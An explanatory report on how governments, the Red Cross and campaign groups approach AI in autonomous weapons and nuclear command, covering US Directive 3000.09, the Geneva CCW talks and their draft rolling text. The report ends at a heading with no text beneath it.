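# Government and civil-society positions on AI in military and nuclear systems

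## The parties, the systems and the kinds of statement

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and guide weapons. They could use the same techniques in the systems that detect a nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Since about 2012 governments, research institutes and campaign groups have argued over how much of a decision to use force may be left to software. No treaty deals specifically with the question. The main forum for it is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 those states ended a week of talks in Geneva by giving themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons. They did not commit to binding rules, according to WAMC's *Nations at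 UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly called for human control of nuclear weapons in a non-binding resolution, which six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against.

### Three uses of AI

The argument over human control mainly concerns autonomous weapons, software that helps people choose targets, and nuclear command. Military AI also includes logistics, surveillance and cyber operations, according to *Frequently asked questions* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation in Geneva that promotes the law of war.

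An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar echo, and the system strikes if the readings match a "target profile". This profile is a general description, such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike. One example is the close-in weapon system, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down missiles as they approach a warship while an operator watches and can stop it. The definition includes landmines, even though they contain no AI, and excludes drones that steer themselves to a target chosen by a person.

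The breadth of that definition explains some contradictions in the news. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, drawing on the German agency DPA, cites experts who see no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. The ICRC calls the use of autonomous weapons "already a reality". Both can be right, because the ICRC counts defensive guns and mines, while most people who speak of "killer robots" mean a machine that hunts people over open ground. The ICRC says armed forces now use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present and nearly always under live supervision. It worries that these limits are eroding as militaries buy swarms and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and dive into it.

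A decision-support system leaves the attack to people. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* gives examples of what such a system may do, such as propose targets, estimate the civilian harm a strike would cause or suggest a course of action. The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israeli army used to list suspected militants in Gaza, according to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972.

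Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing a target list, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons belong to the third phase, while decision support can enter at any of them and so can shape an attack long before anybody fires. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it may strike at once. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if somebody acts on it, but people under pressure tend to trust what a computer tells them, which is known as automation bias. An officer who approves every suggestion is formally in the loop but adds little. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the distinction can blur for this reason. It still matters in diplomacy, because the Geneva talks deal with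 autonomous weapons and decision support has no dedicated forum.

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of linked systems a state uses to detect an attack, plan, make decisions, manage its forces and transmit orders. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, use "AI" in this context only for systems trained on large datasets, not for software that follows pre-programmed rules. The distinction is useful because warning centres have used rule-based software for decades. A model that sorts satellite readings into missile launches and false alarms would count as AI in this sense. This example is hypothetical because nuclear-weapon states rarely disclose details of these systems. The technical objection to such a model is that nobody has a large archive of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so it may do well in simulation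 but fail in real use.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, already covers all of these systems, mainly through three duties. Distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians.

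The ICRC interprets these duties as applying to people. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but a commander has to judge whether the attack is lawful and answer for that judgment. Judging this is harder when the commander does not know what the weapon will hit. States agreed in 2019 that the law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree on whether it is enough. The United States and several other military powers think it is, while the ICRC (2026) wants new binding rules that would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict others.

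### How firmly a statement binds

Governments speak about military AI in many forms, and a sentence in one form can be worth much less than the same sentence in another. From the most binding to the least:

1. Law. A treaty or statute in force obliges a state even when its present government would prefer otherwise. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, makes its parties examine whether a new weapon would be lawful. It reaches only states that joined, and the United States never ratified the protocol.
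2. Internal directive. A ministry's order binds its own staff. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, is the leading example. The department can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country.
3. Treaty position. What a delegation proposes or refuses in negotiations creates no duty, but where decisions need consensus a refusal can determine what law there will be. In a working paper of 4 November 2026 the United States offered five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, a Bulgarian report based on Newsweek. Its argument was that states can adopt and update such rules faster than a treaty.
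4. UN vote. General Assembly resolutions on these subjects are recommendations. They do put each state on record against a fixed text. In October 2026, Anews reports, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons; the Geneva conference, which needed everyone, produced less a few weeks later.
5. Joint declaration. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted at the time that nobody knew whether talks or action would follow.
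6. Speech or press remark. On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's news agency reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both versions, and they are not the same promise.

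The order reflects how binding each kind of statement is, not how much influence it has. Two presidents may be more reluctant to break their word to each other than a delegation is to change its vote. In 2024 a UN committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, and the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* does not list the United States among the opponents or the abstainers. A year later the United States was one of five states to vote against the successor text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Between the two votes, a new US administration took office and informal exchanges in Geneva were added to the text. The tallies alone do not show which change mattered more.

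A government can also decline to support a resolution while endorsing its central request in the same speech. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a diplomat speaking for France, the United Kingdom and the United States on 31 October said the three could not support a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command because it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence, the diplomat repeated their long-standing commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Yet the draft itself asked for human control. The version the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the British and French pledge with approval.

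The three governments appear to support the principle in the speech but oppose it in the vote. These positions may be less contradictory than they seem, because the pledge concerns actions critical to a decision on nuclear use, while the resolution covers all of NC3 and urges governments to publish their policies. A government can keep the pledge and dislike the resolution, although the only objection the three gave to this draft was the one about benefits.

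Press accounts of treaty positions need particular care because they can conflict. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, put France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules in November 2026. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting in The Guardian, put them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

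### The independent side

Outside government, the campaigns want prohibitions. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil-society groups, seeks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on other autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the coalition, supplies much of its legal argument. Its adviser Bonnie Docherty answered the American five-year plan by pointing out that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, РБК-Україна reports. On nuclear weapons, the main group is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Abolitionists see human control over nuclear launch as an interim arrangement at best.

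Research institutes are more inclined than campaigners to lay out options. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), end their comparison with three options for states: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or do nothing specific. They judge that the evidence could justify any of them. RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Brookings Institution in the United States, and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, are closer to defence ministries in the subjects they study and the readers they write for. Their researchers more often ask how armed forces can use AI safely than whether they should use it.

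Some bodies fit neither group. The ICRC is independent of governments, but states gave it its role in the Geneva Conventions, and it speaks to them mostly as a legal adviser. On decision support, it told the UN that computer outputs must support human decisions and never "hinder or replace" them. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute inside the United Nations. There are also hybrids, such as *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), which examined AI and the commander's legal judgment for an expert commission that the Dutch government had set up.

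Governments often fund civil-society organisations that work on these issues. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the study by Blanchard and Bruun. RAND runs research centres for the Pentagon under federal contract. CNAS and RUSI take money from governments and defence companies, and Brookings takes it from foundations, corporations, private donors and some governments. The ICRC and UNIDIR depend mainly on voluntary contributions from states. Human Rights Watch refuses government money and relies on private donations. Such funding is a reason to read a study closely, but it does not reliably predict the study's conclusions. The ICRC, for example, publicly regretted the Geneva outcome of November 2026, for which its own donors were partly responsible.

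People also move between government and civil society. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive and then moved to CNAS. In 2015 he and Michael Horowitz wrote an introduction to autonomous weapons there, which the ICRC cites in its account of how militaries supervise such weapons. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that revised the directive. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, chairs SIPRI's governing board. Such careers give the institutes inside knowledge, but an assessment presented as independent may come from someone who helped write the policy.

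All of this describes democracies. In China and Russia, independent criticism of military policy is scarce, and experts speak mainly through state-linked institutes. Foreigners hear them mainly in track-two dialogues, which are talks between experts who are not officials. Governments know about these talks and often use them. Asia Financial reported in 2024 that, in one such series, Chinese academics told American scholars and retired officials that China's nuclear policy had not changed and called Western assessments "exaggerations".

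Russian readers can at least learn of the dispute from Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*, which reported that Russia, the United States and Israel had found the proposed limits premature and excessive, and that the result disappointed those who wanted tighter rules. Even so, any comparison is uneven, because there is much more domestic criticism of American and British conduct than of Chinese and Russian conduct. That difference reflects how free the critics are at least as much as how the armed forces behave.

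### Five questions for every case

Because the systems, the forms of statement and the speakers vary so much, the same five questions apply to each case.

1. Which function does the statement cover? A promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons leaves out the warning data and the plans on which a president would decide.
2. What must the human do? Officials speak of involvement, oversight, judgment and control, and these are different demands. A person who clicks through a list of targets is involved. Whether that person has "meaningful human control", the standard most campaigners want in law, is a matter of long dispute.
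3. What legal form does the speaker seek? Two governments may agree on every sentence of a text and still disagree on whether it should be a treaty or guidance.
4. What does the government disclose, and can anybody check it? The UN General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies and to inform other states "voluntarily", with an exception for national security and no provision for inspection. For conventional weapons, Anews notes, public information does not always establish how far a human took part in a particular attack.
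5. Does conduct match the words? For targeting in a war, journalists and investigators can sometimes find out from soldiers, documents and the places that were hit. For nuclear command there is almost nothing to compare the words with, unless a government chooses to open its systems or something goes wrong.

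## The United States rule on human judgment in weapons since 2012

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued by Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter on 21 November 2012, was the first public national policy on autonomous weapons. The directive, an order to the Pentagon's own staff, set up a procedure for deciding which of these weapons the United States would build. Two days before it was issued, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic had published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons before any army had them.

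The directive's central rule has stayed the same. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". GlobalSpec, a company that sells technical standards, lists versions dated 21 November 2012, 8 May 2017 and 25 January 2023. President Trump ordered another version in June 2026.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

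The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon in much the same way as the ICRC does, as one that selects its own targets once activated. The category includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, so adding an abort button to an autonomous weapon does not make it semi-autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may search for targets, track them, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile in its last seconds, as long as the operator decides what to hit. "Fire and forget" missiles, which find their target after launch, also count as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on.

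Whether a munition is autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chose its target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not, so a munition that searches for tanks of a chosen model is autonomous.

The directive leaves out mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and munitions that a person steers by hand. It also leaves out systems that are not weapons, so a program that only proposes targets to a headquarters falls outside it. The ICRC's definition, by contrast, includes mines. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and policy site Just Security in July 2026, Noah Tan argues that the American categories can be kept if they are updated.

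### Testing, signatures and exemptions

The directive requires testing for every weapon it covers, autonomous or not. Engineers check the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more input from an operator. Later software changes require further tests.

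The directive gives no figure for an acceptable error rate. It calls for a low probability of failure, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for setting minimum thresholds.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials, twice, unless an exemption applies:

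1. Before formal development, the officials are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.
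2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research chief. By now the sponsors must have demonstrated what they earlier planned. The officials look at test results, operator training, a finished legal review, arrangements to monitor the weapon in use, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour.

All three must approve a weapon, so any one of them can stop it. Early research comes before either review, and fielding does not include tests, exercises or experiments.

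Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against a sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as some jammers do.

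A warship's close-in gun is the standard example of the defensive exemption. A weapon that selects its own targets and attacks people fits none of the four exemptions. Its sponsors would need all the required signatures, but the directive does not forbid officials from signing.

In a case of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review and its criteria. The waiver clause does not mention the testing duties or the ordinary legal review, which are in other parts of the directive.

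Outsiders know very little about how often weapons have gone through this review. Human Rights Watch (2023), assessing the new text, quoted a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress: "no weapon system is known to have gone through the senior level review process". At a briefing for civil society on 30 January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Human Rights Watch also asked for clarity about who decides that a weapon needs review. The new text partly answers this, since the military departments submit their own weapons and a working group advises them if they ask. A service that classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous must document that decision but need not publish it.

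### One munition in two modes

A hypothetical loitering munition shows where the lines fall. It can circle for an hour over a ten-kilometre square, looking for mobile air-defence launchers.

In its operator-approved mode, the munition sends video to a soldier, who picks out one launcher and orders the attack. A munition that could work only this way would be semi-autonomous. It would need tests, a legal review and ordinary procurement approval, but not signatures from the three senior officials.

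In its self-selecting mode, the soldier loads a profile of the launcher, draws the square on a map and launches the munition, which dives at the first object that matches the profile. The weapon is autonomous because the soldier chose only a type of target and an area, and nobody chose that particular launcher. It remains autonomous even if the soldier watches the video and can call off the dive. The defensive exemptions do not cover an attack over enemy territory, so the munition needs both rounds of approval.

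A munition with both semi-autonomous and self-selecting modes must meet the same requirements, even if its crews expect to approve nearly every attack themselves. Without specific approval, a commander may not change the software of a semi-autonomous version in the field to let it select its own targets.

The self-selecting munition would be exempt from review if it circled over its own side's base, under supervision, and attacked only incoming drones. If its owners wanted to use it against soldiers instead of launchers, the change in targets would probably be large enough to require a new review.

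The definitions are less helpful when the link fails. Suppose a soldier sees six launchers in a wood and sends the munition after them, but the video cuts out on the way. If the six are still there, the munition attacks a group that the soldier selected. If they have left and six others of the same model have arrived, it may destroy launchers that nobody selected. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous under the definition, which depends on what its designers intended and on the crew's procedures.

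### What changed in 2023

The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would not select new targets by itself. The 2023 text drops this requirement, although the general duty to keep attacks within the commander's intentions still applies.

Other differences were smaller. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman in the review. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new, and so was the requirement that AI in weapons follow the department's ethical principles. The definition of an autonomous weapon changed "human operator" to "operator", which has no effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

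The Pentagon said the revision left the core of the policy unchanged. Its announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), attributed the update to advances in technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment. Breaking Defense, an American trade publication, reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a new flow chart and a new working group but no major new limits on development. Advocates and experts told its reporter that the revision made the rules easier for weapons developers to follow.

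Human Rights Watch agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, but criticised it as an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, its partner since *Losing Humanity*, thought the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. That is plausible, because a programme manager who knows exactly which questions three officials will ask can prepare the answers, while one facing an obscure procedure may prefer to build something else.

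### Judgment and control

The word "appropriate" makes the American standard flexible. In a 2018 white paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every situation. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that human judgment here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though they need not control it manually.

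The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36, a British organisation named after the weapons-review clause of Additional Protocol I. In a 2013 paper on British policy, it called for such control over individual attacks. It expected most people to reject both a machine that applies force with no human control and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer tells him to, without understanding what is happening. If both are unacceptable, it argued, human control must involve more than pressing a button when told to, and states should negotiate what else it requires.

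Article 36 later said what this required. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user needs accurate information about the weapon, its likely result and the place where it will operate. It also said that people must be able to judge and act in time, and that somebody must be accountable afterwards. It did not set a maximum area or time.

The two standards differ most clearly on particular uses:

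| Use | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves machine-proposed targets every few seconds | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Fails if the operator cannot understand each attack |
| A munition selects launchers for hours over a wide area | Allowed after senior approval | Probably fails, because the commander cannot foresee the individual attacks |
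| A new munition selects its own target at one radar site that the commander has just studied | Needs senior approval before fielding | May pass without any special approval |
| A weapon selects people as targets | Allowed after senior approval | Doubtful from the start; Article 36 later sought a ban |

The American rule is looser than Article 36's standard in some respects and stricter in others. It applies to a weapon's design and bureaucratic review, so it can delay a munition that a careful commander would use under close control. Article 36's standard applies to each attack, so even a well-tested weapon can fail it because of how someone used it.

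The 2018 American white paper also used the button example to argue that "control" is the wrong word. An operator might control every movement of a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex, exercising hardly any judgment. This is a good argument against anybody who wants only to have a person operate the weapon. Article 36 had already made the same complaint about empty button-pressing, but it wanted to prohibit the practice. The directive requires training and an interface that supports informed decisions, but it sets no minimum time for making them.

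### The ban that never existed

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or guarantee that a human will stay "in the loop", meaning that a person selects each target, although journalists have often described it in these ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) already stated that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy did not prohibit these weapons. The 2026 edition repeats that sentence and adds that the directive does not require human control. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, also wrote in the online journal *War on the Rocks* in 2025 that the directive does not require a human in the loop.

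In 2013 Human Rights Watch described the first directive as in effect a moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, because the Defense Department could field them only with high-level approval and the text was due to expire after ten years. But three officials could approve any such weapon, so the directive was a licensing system rather than a moratorium. The 2026 primer imprecisely describes the senior review as also covering semi-autonomous weapons, most of which the directive exempts.

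The primers' account of whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons has changed more than the policy has. The *Defense Primer* of September 2022 stated that the country did not currently have them. The *Defense Primer* of January 2025 stated that it was "not known to" have them. By March 2026, Congress's researchers wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed such weapons. The change may reflect only caution, but the researchers still cannot tell the public whether the approval procedure has ever led to a weapon.

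### The drafters and the campaigners

Paul Scharre, who led the drafting in 2012, wrote an annotated guide to the revised policy, Scharre (2023), which the think tank CNAS published in *NOTEWORTHY*. By June 2026 Horowitz was a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, and was commenting on Trump's new orders, according to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai.

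In a 2015 paper for CNAS, the two men accepted that human control mattered but warned against defining it without looking at how soldiers have actually used weapons. Few bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, knew much about the people below them. They reasoned that a definition nearly every weapon in history would fail cannot explain what is new about autonomy. They proposed a standard close to the directive's, in which people make informed, conscious decisions to use a weapon, with enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and the weapon is well tested and its operators well trained.

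Campaigners can answer that past practice is a poor guide, because the law has tightened since 1945 and much of that bombing would be illegal today. Their main objection is that the human judgment comes too early. *Losing Humanity* imagined a frightened mother running towards her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier may recognise her fear and hold fire, but a machine may detect several armed people moving towards it. Three officials who approved the design years earlier cannot decide whether it should hold fire at that moment, and neither can a commander who launched it an hour before.

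Defenders of the directive reply that a commander should never send such a weapon into that street. Most plausible uses are against radars, ships and vehicles, where the question of the mother's state of mind does not arise. In another 2018 white paper, summarised by CRS, the US government argued that automated target recognition could also make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians. This is the best reason not to prohibit the technology outright, because if it is true, a ban would lead to more deaths. But whether it is true depends on test results for particular weapons, and the department will not even disclose which weapons it has reviewed.

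Machines recognise objects and scenes far better than they did in 2012, which weakens the part of *Losing Humanity* that relied on technical limits but not its argument about responsibility. If a weapon kills a family that nobody intended it to attack, the programmer did not foresee it, the commander may have followed every procedure, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. The directive holds the people who authorise and operate weapons to the law of war, but it does not specify who should answer for a failure that all of them took reasonable care to prevent.

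Scharre's defense of autonomy is also qualified. In a 2016 paper on operational risk, he warned that a fault in an autonomous weapon could repeat across a whole fleet before anyone could intervene, whereas a soldier usually makes one mistake at a time. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he doubted that a complete ban would work but discussed narrower ones, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. His disagreement with Human Rights Watch is therefore more about whether testing and command can contain the danger than about whether it exists.

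### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the secretary of war, as his administration calls the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a yearly review of it. The update should account for rapid changes in AI and ensure that the military adopts systems which "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment or require the department to delete it.

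The 90 days ended on 3 September. Neither Reuters nor the lawyers who analysed the Pentagon's autonomy plans that autumn mentioned a new directive, and no replacement for the 2023 text is confirmed. Congress should know of any change, because a law passed for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain the reasons. Later laws require notice of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. CRS lists these requirements but doesn't name any weapon that has received a waiver. Since the notices go to Congress, a waiver could exist without the public knowing.

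Advocacy groups immediately divided over the memorandum. Rocco, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed it, including the order to update the directive. The Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed it for the reason given in the title of its statement, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Neither group could yet judge the sentence that matters most for weapons, because nobody outside the government had seen the directive's new wording.

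Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that he could foresee AI determining which targets to hit, but that humans would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported his remarks alongside the memorandum. They suggest that the existing wording could already permit such a use, because confidence of that kind comes from testing and is easily compatible with "appropriate levels of human judgment". Such confidence would not satisfy Article 36, which wants a person to understand the individual attack.

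The department is under internal pressure to move faster. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a plan, with a target date of 1 October 2027. In the meantime a small Pentagon office will try out a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This process would not exempt a weapon from review under the 2023 directive, because the directive's rules on testing and fielding apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes, though an updated directive could change that.

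The best recent evidence on whether weapons developers follow such rules is a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The survey, published on 14 October 2026, questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had at least begun to apply the department's six tenets for responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

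The audit does not show that anybody broke Directive 3000.09, because it covered only ten projects, some of which were at an early stage and not all of which were weapons. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who led the review, distinguished that memo from a formal instruction. Monitoring is a formal requirement, however, for an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. Before the weapon is fielded, the three officials must verify that a "monitoring regime is in place".

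## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American armed forces. In Geneva, states have tried to agree on rules for all armed forces under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention is a short framework treaty with five protocols, each on one kind of weapon or one problem. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols but can choose which, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that ratified it. But the parties decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a new protocol, even one it would never join.

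Campaigners often cite blinding lasers as a case where the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons worked. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely.

### From expert meetings to a three-year mandate

The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. One of the group's eleven guiding principles, agreed in 2019, is that humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

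About every five years, the parties hold a review conference, which can order negotiations on a new protocol. The December 2021 conference did not order any. According to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021), Russia, the United States and other countries opposed a mandate for a treaty, and the parties let the expert group continue without a concrete goal. The ICRC counted this among the "missed opportunities" for binding rules.

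In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly asked states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. A month later the parties gave the experts three more years, which took up that whole period without any treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticized the convention for committing itself to a "low level of ambition", with ten days of meetings a year.

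The experts' task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are draft clauses, and an instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a code of conduct. Because the mandate left that choice open, supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same clauses. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered them in a "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on. By September 2025, 42 states considered the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*.

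### The rolling text, box by box

The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five numbered boxes. It describes its wording as provisional because no part has consensus until the whole text does.

**Box I** characterises the weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening, which is close to the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target's parameters, or if it destroys objects or injures people instead of killing them. The box therefore covers the self-selecting mode of the loitering munition described earlier. As drafted, it also covers a warship's close-in gun in automatic mode, although it lets states exclude certain types of system later. An opening phrase that limits the text to the scope of the convention is in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The convention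 deals with armed conflict, so a police drone would fall outside it.

**Box II** restates existing law. Humanitarian law covers all weapons, including future ones, and places duties on states and people, not on machines. Where no treaty applies, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people. This rule is the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at The Hague in 1899.

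**Box III** contains the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The prohibitions cover:

- weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason;
- weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires;
- attacks on civilians or civilian objects with any autonomous weapon.

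States must also not make, buy or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. Most of this is already illegal. The clause on effects adds the most, because it applies the general ban on indiscriminate attacks to machines that their users cannot predict.

All other autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase is a compromise between the campaigners' "control" and the "judgement" and flexibility of the American standard. The box lists measures that states should take to achieve this but does not define the phrase. States should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, have a person assess the legal obligations, and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.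 People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself. Its operators should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

A soldier who limits the loitering munition to one hour, a ten-kilometre square and a target profile has already taken several of these steps. Nobody has to approve each launcher as a target. The box sets no maximum time or area, so each state would decide whether a commander can foresee the effects of using the munition for an hour over a square that size.

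**Box IV** covers the weapon's life cycle. It says states should review the weapon's legality, review it again after significant modifications, test the weapon realistically, train its users, and reduce bias in its data and automation bias. States should do this "in addition to their legal obligations", words that both main campaign groups wanted to remove. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) pointed out that many states are already obliged to conduct legal reviews, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for the section to be written as requirements.

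**Box V** deals with accountability. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must ensure individual accountability, investigate incidents and suppress violations. They should also provide understandable interfaces, written guidance and training. Neither Box V nor the American directive specifies who is accountable for a death that nobody caused through carelessness.

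### What the Red Cross and the campaign wanted to add

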